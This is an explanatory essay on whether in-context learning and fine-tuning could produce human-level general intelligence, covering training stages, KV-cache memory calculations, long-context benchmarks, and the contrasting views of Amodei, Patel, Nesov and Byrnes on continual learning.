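# Whether in-context learning and fine-tuning can yield human-level general intelligence

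## How language models learn, and what human-level intelligence is taken to mean

In-context learning and fine-tuning are the two ways a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can pick up something new after its main training. In-context learning happens while the model is in use, when someone supplies instructions, documents or worked examples along with a question and the model's answers change accordingly. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether the two, carried far enough, could produce human-level general intelligence. Some of the disagreement is about how the systems behave, but a good deal of it comes from people using "learning" and "intelligence" to mean different things.

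### Weights, activations and the context window

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete.

The adjustable numbers inside the function are its weights. Training sets them, and they normally don't change once the model is in use. The largest of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an openly documented release from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes.

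Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from a particular text. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network revises that list using the weights and the lists at earlier positions in the text. The same weights produce different activations for different texts. When the software discards a text, it also discards the activations computed from it.

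The context window is the amount of text and other input that a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. Instructions, attached documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output all have to fit in it. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens.

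### The stages of a model's life

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The weights start out random. Training software takes a stretch of text from a vast corpus, has the network predict each next token, and measures the error as a loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.02 means a loss of about 3.9; a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1. Calculus shows in which direction to move each weight so that the loss falls, and the software moves every weight a little that way:

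w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. The K2 Team ran this procedure over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data for its largest model.

The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, a stage it calls mid-training. The objective stayed the same, but the training texts grew longer, from 8,000 tokens in pretraining to 512,000 by the end of mid-training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar course of about 12 trillion tokens, with the last 0.9 trillion used to extend the context window to a million tokens. So the ability to use a long context itself comes from changes to the weights.

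The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want and continue training the model on them. The computation is the same as in pretraining, except that the target is the desired answer instead of the next text in a web page. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, places this stage between pretraining and a final round of alignment to people's preferences. The most common method for that final round is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns from human comparisons of answers how to score them, and developers use its scores to train the language model.

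Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the scoring model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program or a known answer to an arithmetic problem. The model attempts each task many times. If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest scheme, the software then makes the two successes more probable, with a strength of 0.75, and the six failures less probable, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average, so the weights do not change. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the advantage of this method. A program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in that model's training set, so its developers did not have to train a separate scoring model, whose noise might have overwhelmed the signal.

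The order of these last stages varies. Mellum 2 went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team reversed this order for its largest model. It trained a separate copy by reinforcement learning in each of five domains (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate), merged their weights, and then used supervised fine-tuning to repair the remaining weaknesses. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and supervised fine-tuning took 8.6.

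A common objection to supervised fine-tuning is that a model which only reproduces demonstrations will at best match its demonstrators. This objection does not automatically apply to the frontier systems of 2026, because they are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards any solution that passes the check, including those nobody demonstrated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that his company sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning, over a wide variety of tasks, that it saw in pretraining. Whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones is disputed. An objection to fixed weights still applies in full, because the weights stop changing after reinforcement learning just as they do after supervised fine-tuning.

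Once training ends, the developer releases the model and its weights stay fixed. As Transformer points out, a user's praise for an answer has no effect on them. Apparent memory between conversations comes from a separate store of notes, which software looks up and places in the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A fixed-weight model with a harness can therefore keep accumulating material, but all its learning in use happens in the context or in external notes.

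### One invented notation, two ways to teach it

Suppose a company wants its model to work with a symbol that appears in no textbook, where a ◊ b means "multiply a by b, then add a". For example, 2 ◊ 5 = 12 and 4 ◊ 1 = 8.

The first route is in-context learning. Someone writes the rule and a few examples into the prompt, followed by "6 ◊ 3 =". The network computes activations for the whole prompt, and the positions near the end draw on the rule near the beginning, which raises the probability of "24". The weights don't change, so in a new conversation without the rule, the model is no better at using ◊ than before. The explanation therefore has to be supplied each time. If it takes 100 tokens and people ask 10,000 questions in separate conversations, it adds a million tokens of input. Software can lower the cost by storing and reusing some of the computation. The cost per question is small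 for a 100-token rule but can be large for a body of practice that fills 100,000 tokens.

A model can give the right answer without applying the rule. If the last example before the question is "6 ◊ 2 = 18" and the correct answer is also 18, the model might just be repeating it. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a controlled test to distinguish copying a nearby example from combining information from across the prompt. Of 17 models, about a third favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the answer that fitted the rule. The term "in-context learning" therefore covers both copying and combining information.

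The second route is fine-tuning. A developer writes several hundred questions with answers, and training software runs through them a number of times, adjusting the weights slightly so that "24" becomes more probable after "6 ◊ 3 =". Afterwards the model can handle ◊ in every conversation without an explanation in the prompt. The change lasts as long as that copy of the weights does. Most of the work comes at the start, in preparing examples and running the training, and each later question is short. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation and gives it as the reason that the two methods are hard to compare on equal computing power.

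Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on invented formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings that obey a made-up grammar. They tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights and scored each on how reliably it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. In-context learning used at most 32 strings so that the examples fit every model's context window, and the model families' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. This gap is partly due to the number of examples, but fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number. The advantage disappeared on related languages with altered rules, where both methods did well only on the language closest to the original.

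Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got a different ranking because they tested whether a model could draw consequences from new information. In one test, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences about fictional celebrities in which the name came before the description, then gave it the description and asked for the name. Accuracy was near zero, but the model was almost always right when it had the same sentences in its context. Their preliminary trials with "derivatoids", a made-up procedure for transforming expressions, similar to calculus, are closest to the ◊ example. In-context learning again did better on combinations of rules that the training examples had left out, most clearly when there were few examples.

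The two studies are compatible. Fine-tuning worked better for producing output similar to the examples when there were plenty of them, while models could more easily reverse and combine information given in the context. Neither study tested a 2026 frontier model, and Ghosh and colleagues used base models without instruction training, so the sizes of the differences may not hold for current models.

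Lampinen and colleagues also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as in-context learning or better. For ◊, a model with the rule in its prompt would generate practice problems for training the next version. A related technique, context distillation, trains a model to behave as if a given context were in its prompt, even when it isn't.

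### LoRA and catastrophic forgetting

Changing all the weights of a large model to teach it one notation is wasteful. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A network's weights are stored in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. A company can keep one adapter for ◊ and another for its legal documents, and swap them as needed. Because the matrices B and A are so thin, they can express only certain changes to W. Transformer reports that the technique suits small updates but cannot handle larger changes of skill.

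Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because the update rule above lowers the loss on ◊ without taking account of anything else, yet the weights it changes are also used for French grammar and long division. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally states the aim that, after task k, the learner should have a low total loss over all tasks from 1 to k, even though the data for the earlier tasks are no longer fully available. One common remedy is to mix some old material into the new. How badly large models forget is an empirical question, and the survey cites work in which part of the apparently lost ability proved recoverable.

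Forgetting is the classic obstacle to continual learning. Most people use the term roughly as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it, to mean a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, but they disagree about whether the weights have to change. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, the updating of weights, and says a model that looks things up in a database is consulting notes. Hou and colleagues count external memories and libraries of skills as places where learning can accumulate. A fixed-weight model with a good harness may already learn continually in this broader sense, but by definition it cannot in the narrower one. Experiments can determine whether such a system keeps improving, at what, and for how long.

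### Two senses of general intelligence

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no fixed meaning either. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), notes that OpenAI described AGI as here or close when it released its model Astra in September 2026, but that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had said in 2023 that it had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, so the early language models count as general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

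In this usage, general intelligence means being able to perform a wide range of tasks, and "human-level" means performing them as well as people do. How the system acquired its abilities is irrelevant. A system that can do the work of an accountant and a molecular biologist qualifies, even if its developers needed a large set of training examples for each job.

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed a different measure. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into the system, how much experience it received and how hard it was to get from that experience to the new tasks. Chollet argues that skill alone is ambiguous evidence because, given unlimited data, a developer can get high performance on almost any chosen task from a system that isn't good at learning. If one learner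 masters a task after three examples and another reaches the same score after three thousand, they count the same by range of tasks, but the first is far ahead by efficiency. One part of this measure is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, uses a similar sense when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do despite having read far less. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a conference talk that everyone discusses how smart AI agents are but nobody discusses how much they learn.

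How efficiently a language model learns depends on whether its pretraining is counted. A pretrained model that learns ◊ from three lines in its context seems quick, until one includes the trillions of tokens that made this possible. Which figure to compare with a person's depends on what one takes pretraining to correspond to. Amodei places it somewhere between human learning and the evolution that shaped the human brain, which would justify leaving out some of those tokens. Someone who sees pretraining as the counterpart of schooling would count them all.

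### Three separate questions

Much of the debate runs together three questions about what might suffice for human-level intelligence, in either sense.

One question is whether a model with fixed weights and a long context could reach human-level general intelligence. It would have to keep everything it learns after release in its context window or its notes, and be able to use it there. This is plainly feasible for a single notation, but doubtful for a subject with hundreds of new ideas, each of which makes sense only to someone who has understood the ones before it.

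Another question is whether repeated fine-tuning could produce human-level general intelligence. Context length does not limit this approach, but each new skill needs training data, which a person or a program has to produce from raw experience. The training must also teach the model what follows from a new fact, and not only its wording, without damaging what the model already knew.

The last question is whether in-context learning and fine-tuning together could produce human-level general intelligence. A system might pick up new material in context, where it can manipulate the material freely, work out what follows, and train the results into its weights before the context fills up. The combination might succeed even if neither method could alone, because their weaknesses differ. In-context learning is quick and flexible but does not last, while fine-tuning lasts but tends to be slow and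 narrow. If the combination did succeed, that would not show that a long context was enough by itself.

Amodei holds that pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he is not sure. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model with fixed weights cannot learn as people do. He thinks human brains run a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to plan or practise. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that a system could first learn things in context and then carry them into its weights through further training. Some think the question matters less than it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Transformer, says language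 models would transform the world even if they never learned continually, but Patel doubts that systems unable to learn on the job will bring huge changes.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei makes a claim about what models will be able to do. He accepts that they need far more data than people and guesses that this probably does not matter. Byrnes makes a claim about how new understanding comes about, and he warns readers not to infer from his essay that language models cannot scale to superintelligence. A model could fail by his standard and still do most of the work that people now do.

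## The view that broad training and a long context are enough

Amodei put the case for this view most fully in his February 2026 interview with Patel. A pretrained model already has more knowledge of samurai, baseball and low-pass filters than he does, and he thinks such breadth might by itself make models better than people at everything. A new employee spends months learning things that a model may have already learned in training. Every copy of the model shares the results of that training, so even very expensive training might pay for itself.

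Amodei also expects broad training to produce skills that nobody taught. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a wide scrape of the web, began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies pay for training environments that teach a model to use Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety in its environments for general skill to emerge, as it did in pretraining, and is not trying to cover every skill.

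The model has to learn in context whatever training leaves out. Amodei compares in-context learning to human learning on the job, but calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". He adds that a million tokens is a lot, and that a person would need days or weeks to read them. His estimate is reasonable, since a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

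He concludes that the two together "may just be enough", but says that there may be gaps and that he expects these methods to deliver at least a large fraction of his country of geniuses. He is more confident that existing methods can generate trillions of dollars of revenue. Anthropic is also working on models that learn on the job, and he sees a good chance of success within a year or two. But he suspects that continual learning may not be a barrier at all. People once said that language models could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they could not reason, and those barriers disappeared as the models grew.

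Amodei gives a 90 per cent chance that the country of geniuses will arrive within ten years. He attributes the other 10 per cent to possible upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and to doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel. He also has a hunch, which he calls more like 50/50, that it will take one to three years. These odds cover any route to that outcome, and he gives no number for the narrower claim that broad training and in-context learning will suffice.

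### The video editor and the codebase

Patel tested the argument against the work of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes, his audience's preferences and the trade-offs between them. He asked when a model would be able to learn on the job the skill that an editor has after six months.

Amodei answered that the system would replace those six months with research at the start. It would use a computer to look through Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people said about the interviews online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thinks the main obstacle is unreliable computer use. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months.

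Patel thought that this missed the problem. Even on text-only tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, he gets work he rates seven out of ten and cannot coach the model to do better. He had described the difficulty in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When he and a model wrote an essay together, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he rewrote a few paragraphs. That improvement was gone by the end of the session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing written instructions to the next.

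Amodei turned to programming, where an engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase but a model can read it into its context. He said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his position, since context is enough for programming if reading the codebase gives the model everything a person would have learned on the job.

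Both of them can be right about code, but people still dispute how much of other jobs gets written down. An edit history records that somebody cut a scene, but the reason may have come up only in conversation, or never have been put into words. Codebases have the same gap on a smaller scale. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the software had condensed the session to save space and left out the reason for the change.

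Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought much of this depended on technique. A programmer can record the reason for an optimisation in a code comment, and a writer can start each session with a curated set of past corrections. These remedies work for lessons that someone has noticed and can put into words. Patel's editors improved by noticing many small things for themselves, so a model in their place would have to make its own observations as it worked and record the ones that mattered.

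In his essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would understand his channel after six months as well as a person would. Amodei expected such an editor sooner, giving roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three years of early 2026 and a 95 to 99 per cent chance that it would arrive within ten.

### How much context a job needs

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI systems, calculates that a context window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day. He thinks this is more than enough to become competent at a new job, provided that the work is mostly text.

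*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a design for the long-term memory of personal assistants, also assumes 30,000 tokens a day, about a third of the 85,500 that it assumes a person says, hears, reads and writes. At the higher rate, 15 million tokens last 175 days, which would still just about cover the editor's six months. Neither daily figure is a measurement of what a job requires.

Video is harder to fit into a context window. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives a limit of 600 images per request. At one frame a second, 600 images cover ten minutes of a three-hour interview. An agent could work from the transcript and look at the footage in pieces, but its context would then fill up with notes about the footage.

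### The memory calculation

Amodei told Patel that longer contexts are an engineering problem, because serving them means storing the whole KV cache. This is the part of the activations that a model has to keep while it works. At each layer, every token produces a key, which later tokens use to judge whether it is relevant to them, and a value, which carries the information they then take from it. Software stores both so that the model doesn't have to process the entire text again for each new word. A key or value consists of several lists of numbers, one for each key-value head, and the head dimension is the length of each list. So

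bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number. That gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB for each token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) uses the same formula and arrives at 41.9 GB for 128,000 tokens. Fifteen million tokens need 4.9 TB, about 35 times as much as the model's own weights. The text itself would take up less than 70 MB.

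Newer designs need much less memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports about 70 KB a token for a model that stores a compressed version of the keys and values. *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates the cache size for Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep an entry for every token. The other 48 keep a state of fixed size. Those 16 layers have 4 heads of dimension 256, so at two bytes per number they need 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes a token, or half that at one byte per number. The cache in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is smaller still, at about 2 per cent of the size of a standard one with 8 heads of dimension 128 when the context is a million tokens long. The last row of the table applies that percentage to an 80-layer model like Llama and assumes that it would still hold at 15 million tokens.

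| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for 1 million tokens | Cache for 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 327,680 | 328 GB | 4.9 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 70 GB | 1.05 TB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 2 bytes per number | 65,536 | 66 GB | 0.98 TB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1 byte per number | 32,768 | 33 GB | 0.49 TB |
| 2 per cent of an 80-layer standard cache | about 6,550 | 6.6 GB | about 0.1 TB |

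Nesov points out that one rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has about 14 TB of fast memory, compared with roughly 1 TB in earlier servers, and he expects systems with 147 TB in 2028. A 14 TB rack could hold the model and two of the Llama caches, which is a lot of hardware for two users. If each cache took 0.1 TB, the rack could hold more than a hundred. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes shrinking the cache further by sharing it between layers and storing the numbers at four bits each. Amodei's confidence looks reasonable on memory alone.

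A long context requires more computation as well as more memory. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so reading a text 15 times as long takes about 225 times as many comparisons. Such a model also goes through the whole cache again for every token it writes. Operators can move a cache to cheaper storage between sessions, but at the 5 GB a second that Kfir and Kfir use as an example, loading 4.9 TB takes 16 minutes. Other models can't use the cache, so each new version has to read the text of the 500 days again, though a better model might get more out of it.

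A cheaper option is to keep summaries or extracted facts instead of the full record, as many products do. Kfir and Kfir cite an earlier test on 97 questions about past conversations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 92 per cent correctly when it read the whole history, but ChatGPT, using the same model with its memory feature, answered only 58 per cent correctly. They warn that the test does not isolate the cause of the gap, and that a comparison by a vendor of memory software had the opposite result. Still, the result of the 97-question test fits Patel's experience with summaries and is a reason to want the long context itself.

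The context windows of available models are well short of 15 million tokens. *Context window and pricing comparison*, a table checked in September 2026, lists 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and almost the same for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. LLM Gateway (2026), a service that resells access to models, lists 2 million for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Meta claims 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but according to AI Central's *The million token models*, independent testing suggests that its recall gets worse beyond one million. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had about 2 million, so the largest windows in common use have hardly grown since then.

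Longer prompts still cost more. When Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026, Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI above 272,000 (Willison, 2026, *13th March 2026*). At GPT-6 Astra's listed rate of $10 per million input tokens, a 15-million-token prompt would cost $150 each time, before any discount for reusing a stored cache.

### Accuracy as the context fills

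Patel also told Amodei that people see models get worse at using their context when it becomes very long. Amodei replied that developers may train a model at one length and serve it at a longer one. He said this is still worth offering, but quality can suffer. If that is the cause, the remedy is to train at longer lengths.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores of 26 models fall as the context grows from 8,000 to a million tokens. It compared each model's average score over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens with its average over all lengths up to a million, giving more weight to the longer stretches. The second score was lower by an average of 24.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 per cent, and the worst model lost 60.5 per cent. For models with windows shorter than a million tokens, the software cut out the middle of the text, so part of their loss comes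 from material they never received.

A small cache does not seem to guarantee a large drop in performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a small cache, lost 17 per cent on the same scores, less than the group average.

The losses depended heavily on the task. To test retrieval, Huang and colleagues hid eight closely related items in a long text, and the model had to tell them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50 when they included the longer texts. To test in-context learning, they gave the models a large block of labelled examples and then a new item to classify. Gemini's average on this test was 98 up to a million tokens, and GPT-5.2, which had lost nearly half of its retrieval score, also reached 98. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that real learning happens in context, and that it can still work at lengths where precise recall fails. But sorting items into categories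 from examples is much easier than learning a new body of knowledge from a supplied text, or an editor's judgement from six months of corrections.

Results are worse when a model has to combine evidence from many places. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions whose answers depend on a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 80 at 128,000 tokens and 51 at a million. The versions with 4 and 10 million tokens exceeded the models' limits, so *CorpusQA* used them to test retrieval systems and agents with external memory instead. *LOCA-bench* (2026) varied the amount of material in an agent's environment. Most models completed over 70 per cent of tasks at 8,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped quickly as the amount of material grew, though less so for the frontier models.

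A long context can also make a model more likely to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no loss. When asked about people or things that do not appear in the documents, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer 42 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54 per cent of the time at 128,000.

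Published training schedules fit Amodei's explanation well. The K2 Team, for example, lengthened its training texts only in the much smaller stage after pretraining. Newer models have also improved. OpenAI's average score up to a million tokens on the three basic skills that Huang and colleagues tested (retrieval, aggregation and multi-step reasoning) rose from 59 with GPT-5.2 to 79 with GPT-5.5. Their study can't show whether longer training texts were the reason.

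Other results point to an additional cause. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and found that both were worst at using evidence in the middle of the text. DeepSeek built V4 for contexts of a million tokens, so too little training on long texts is unlikely to explain a weakness at 16,000. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. Several frontier models did well on the easier versions, but every model's score collapsed as the difficulty rose. Training on longer texts may reduce part of the loss but still leave models poor at answering hard questions about texts that fit in their context.

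Training at 15 million tokens would also be difficult. Patel suggested that with the same computing power, a model can train on fewer texts if each one is longer. In his 2025 essay he had made a similar point about reinforcement learning for computer use, where an agent may work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Learning to use 500 days of experience well would presumably require examples in which something from the first months matters much later, and these are slow to collect.

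Nesov thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could plausibly teach models to use such contexts. He also argues that recall is the wrong standard, because a person who read a book a year ago has kept the skill but forgotten the words, and a model on the job only needs to do as well as that. Byrnes does not accept longer context as a substitute for human learning, but researchers could apply Nesov's standard by giving a model the record of 500 days in one job and comparing its work on the next day with an experienced employee's. Retrieval scores at a million tokens are only indirect evidence of how well the model would do.

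## The view that a fixed-weight model cannot learn as people do

Someone who spends years in a job develops new ways of thinking, and Steven Byrnes does not believe that a model with fixed weights can get those from text of any length. He thinks that asking how much of a job a model can hold in its context, as Nesov and Amodei do, misses this difficulty. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he complains that people who discuss continual learning mostly worry about models losing track of information. He is more concerned with their failure to build new knowledge, which longer contexts and better notes would not fix.

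### What Byrnes counts as learning

His standard examples are the deep Q-network, which DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013; AlphaZero, which learned board games in 2017 by playing against itself; and the human brain over a lifetime. Each has a way of choosing the next action and at least one rule for permanently changing its weights so that it does better later. A deep Q-network, for example, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. For a move in its experience, training software compares that estimate with

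r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The software then adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to this figure. The method is called temporal-difference learning. The first estimates are worthless, but an improvement in one of them gives the others a better target, so the updates build on each other.

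Byrnes uses these examples to identify three features of what he calls "real" continual learning. First, it produces knowledge, meaning new ways of understanding the world, as well as up-to-date information. Second, its capacity is open-ended, so new learning can build on old all the way from random weights to expertise. Third, it can discover things without being shown them, as when an Atari agent improves without expert play to copy, or when people invented language, mathematics and science without outside teachers.

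A commenter on the essay objected that people need data too, since babies raised in a box would never learn to speak. That is true, but the third mark still holds. The Atari agent also gets data from the game, but it gets no examples of good play.

Byrnes adds that no system of notes could replace the 20 years it takes a 15-year-old to become a leading expert, and that no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. The GPT-2 comparison is weaker, because GPT-5 is presumably a much larger network as well as a better-trained one.

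### The sealed datacenter and the unknown science

Byrnes imagines Amodei's country of geniuses in a data center filled with real human geniuses, living in a virtual reality and sealed off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years. By the end, they would have developed entirely new fields of science and schools of philosophy. Language models with fixed weights could match this only by working with ideas that existed solely in their contexts, because their weights would have been set before the isolation began.

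Byrnes asks whether a model could understand, criticise and build on a science wildly different from anything in its training data, even with a giant textbook on the subject in its context. He answers "absolutely not". If he is right, longer contexts alone cannot produce the century of discovery, because a model that can't build on a finished textbook is unlikely to do better with its own unfinished one. He allows that future models might reproduce what the geniuses would do in one minute, since people can't learn much in a minute either.

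In the comments, he describes a version that a developer could run. The developer would train a model on data with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context, and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. Linear algebra consists of many ideas, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, that are explained in terms of one another, so almost any sentence in the textbooks connects one unknown idea with another. A student gets through them because her brain changes as she reads, and after a few weeks the same sentence makes sense. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would not help much.

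The argument against relying on long contexts depends mainly on this prediction, for which Byrnes has only indirect evidence. He said nobody had done the experiment, but pointed out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, that models are more likely to fail in odd private codebases, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new concepts. But companies might spend that money only because pretraining is the cheapest way to teach a very large number of facts, and the remark about mathematicians applies to the models available when he wrote.

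Models complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours and require that person to learn a good deal along the way. Byrnes discounts this as evidence against his view, arguing that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of non-stop reading, could do such tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but then only tests with unfamiliar material can count against his view.

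### Copying a network while it learns

Byrnes argues for the claim in his essay's title with a thought experiment about a transformer, the network design behind most language models. Suppose a developer trains one to predict the moves of a deep Q-network over a million steps of learning the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves to skilled play. The developer then fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play by choosing the most likely next move. The deep Q-network would keep improving if its training continued. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to the point where it played far better than anything in its training data, even with a context window that held all 10 million moves.

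He accepts that an ideal learner, Solomonoff induction, could do it. This mathematical scheme combines the predictions of every possible computer program. It gives a program k bits long an initial probability of 2^−k, so short programs count for more. As data come in, the scheme drops every program that would have produced something different and predicts from the rest. One of the programs runs Breakout and the deep Q-network together, including the learning rule. If that program is k bits long, the scheme's total loss, measured by −ln p as in pretraining, never exceeds k × ln 2, however long the history gets. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, and the scheme ends up predicting how the network will change. This is a theorem, but no computer can run the scheme, partly because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output.

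Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, applies the same kind of mixture to complete histories of actions and observations, and adds the rule that an agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. A copy that plays by itself needs a rule like this because, if it treated its own moves as evidence of what the original would have done, one bad guess could make the next more likely.

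Training a transformer can select only among the functions that a network of its size can compute in a forward pass, which is one run from the input to the next token. To imitate a network with a different design and update rule as it learns, a transformer with fixed weights would have to reproduce in its activations everything that happens while the other network changes its weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps, which means running the algorithm itself rather than imitating it. He also does not expect developers to find the right algorithm by searching. He says that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms have covered about 100 bits of choices, a tiny amount compared with the source code of one such algorithm.

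A commenter replied with a conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, which is a fully general way of learning from evidence. The commenter asked whether Byrnes thought that the conjecture was false, that the approximation was poor, or that in-context learning ran out of some capacity before it ran out of context. Byrnes had no opinion on the first two. He answered that Bayesian inference can do only as well as its hypothesis space, and that the true hypothesis lies far outside the transformer's, whatever the length of the context. Bayes's rule bears out the first half of this answer. The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data D is

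P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D)

so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The rule has no bearing on which hypotheses a trained transformer can represent, and that is where the two disagree. A transformer might also contain something close enough to the truth to be useful, in which case it would learn well for a while and then stop.

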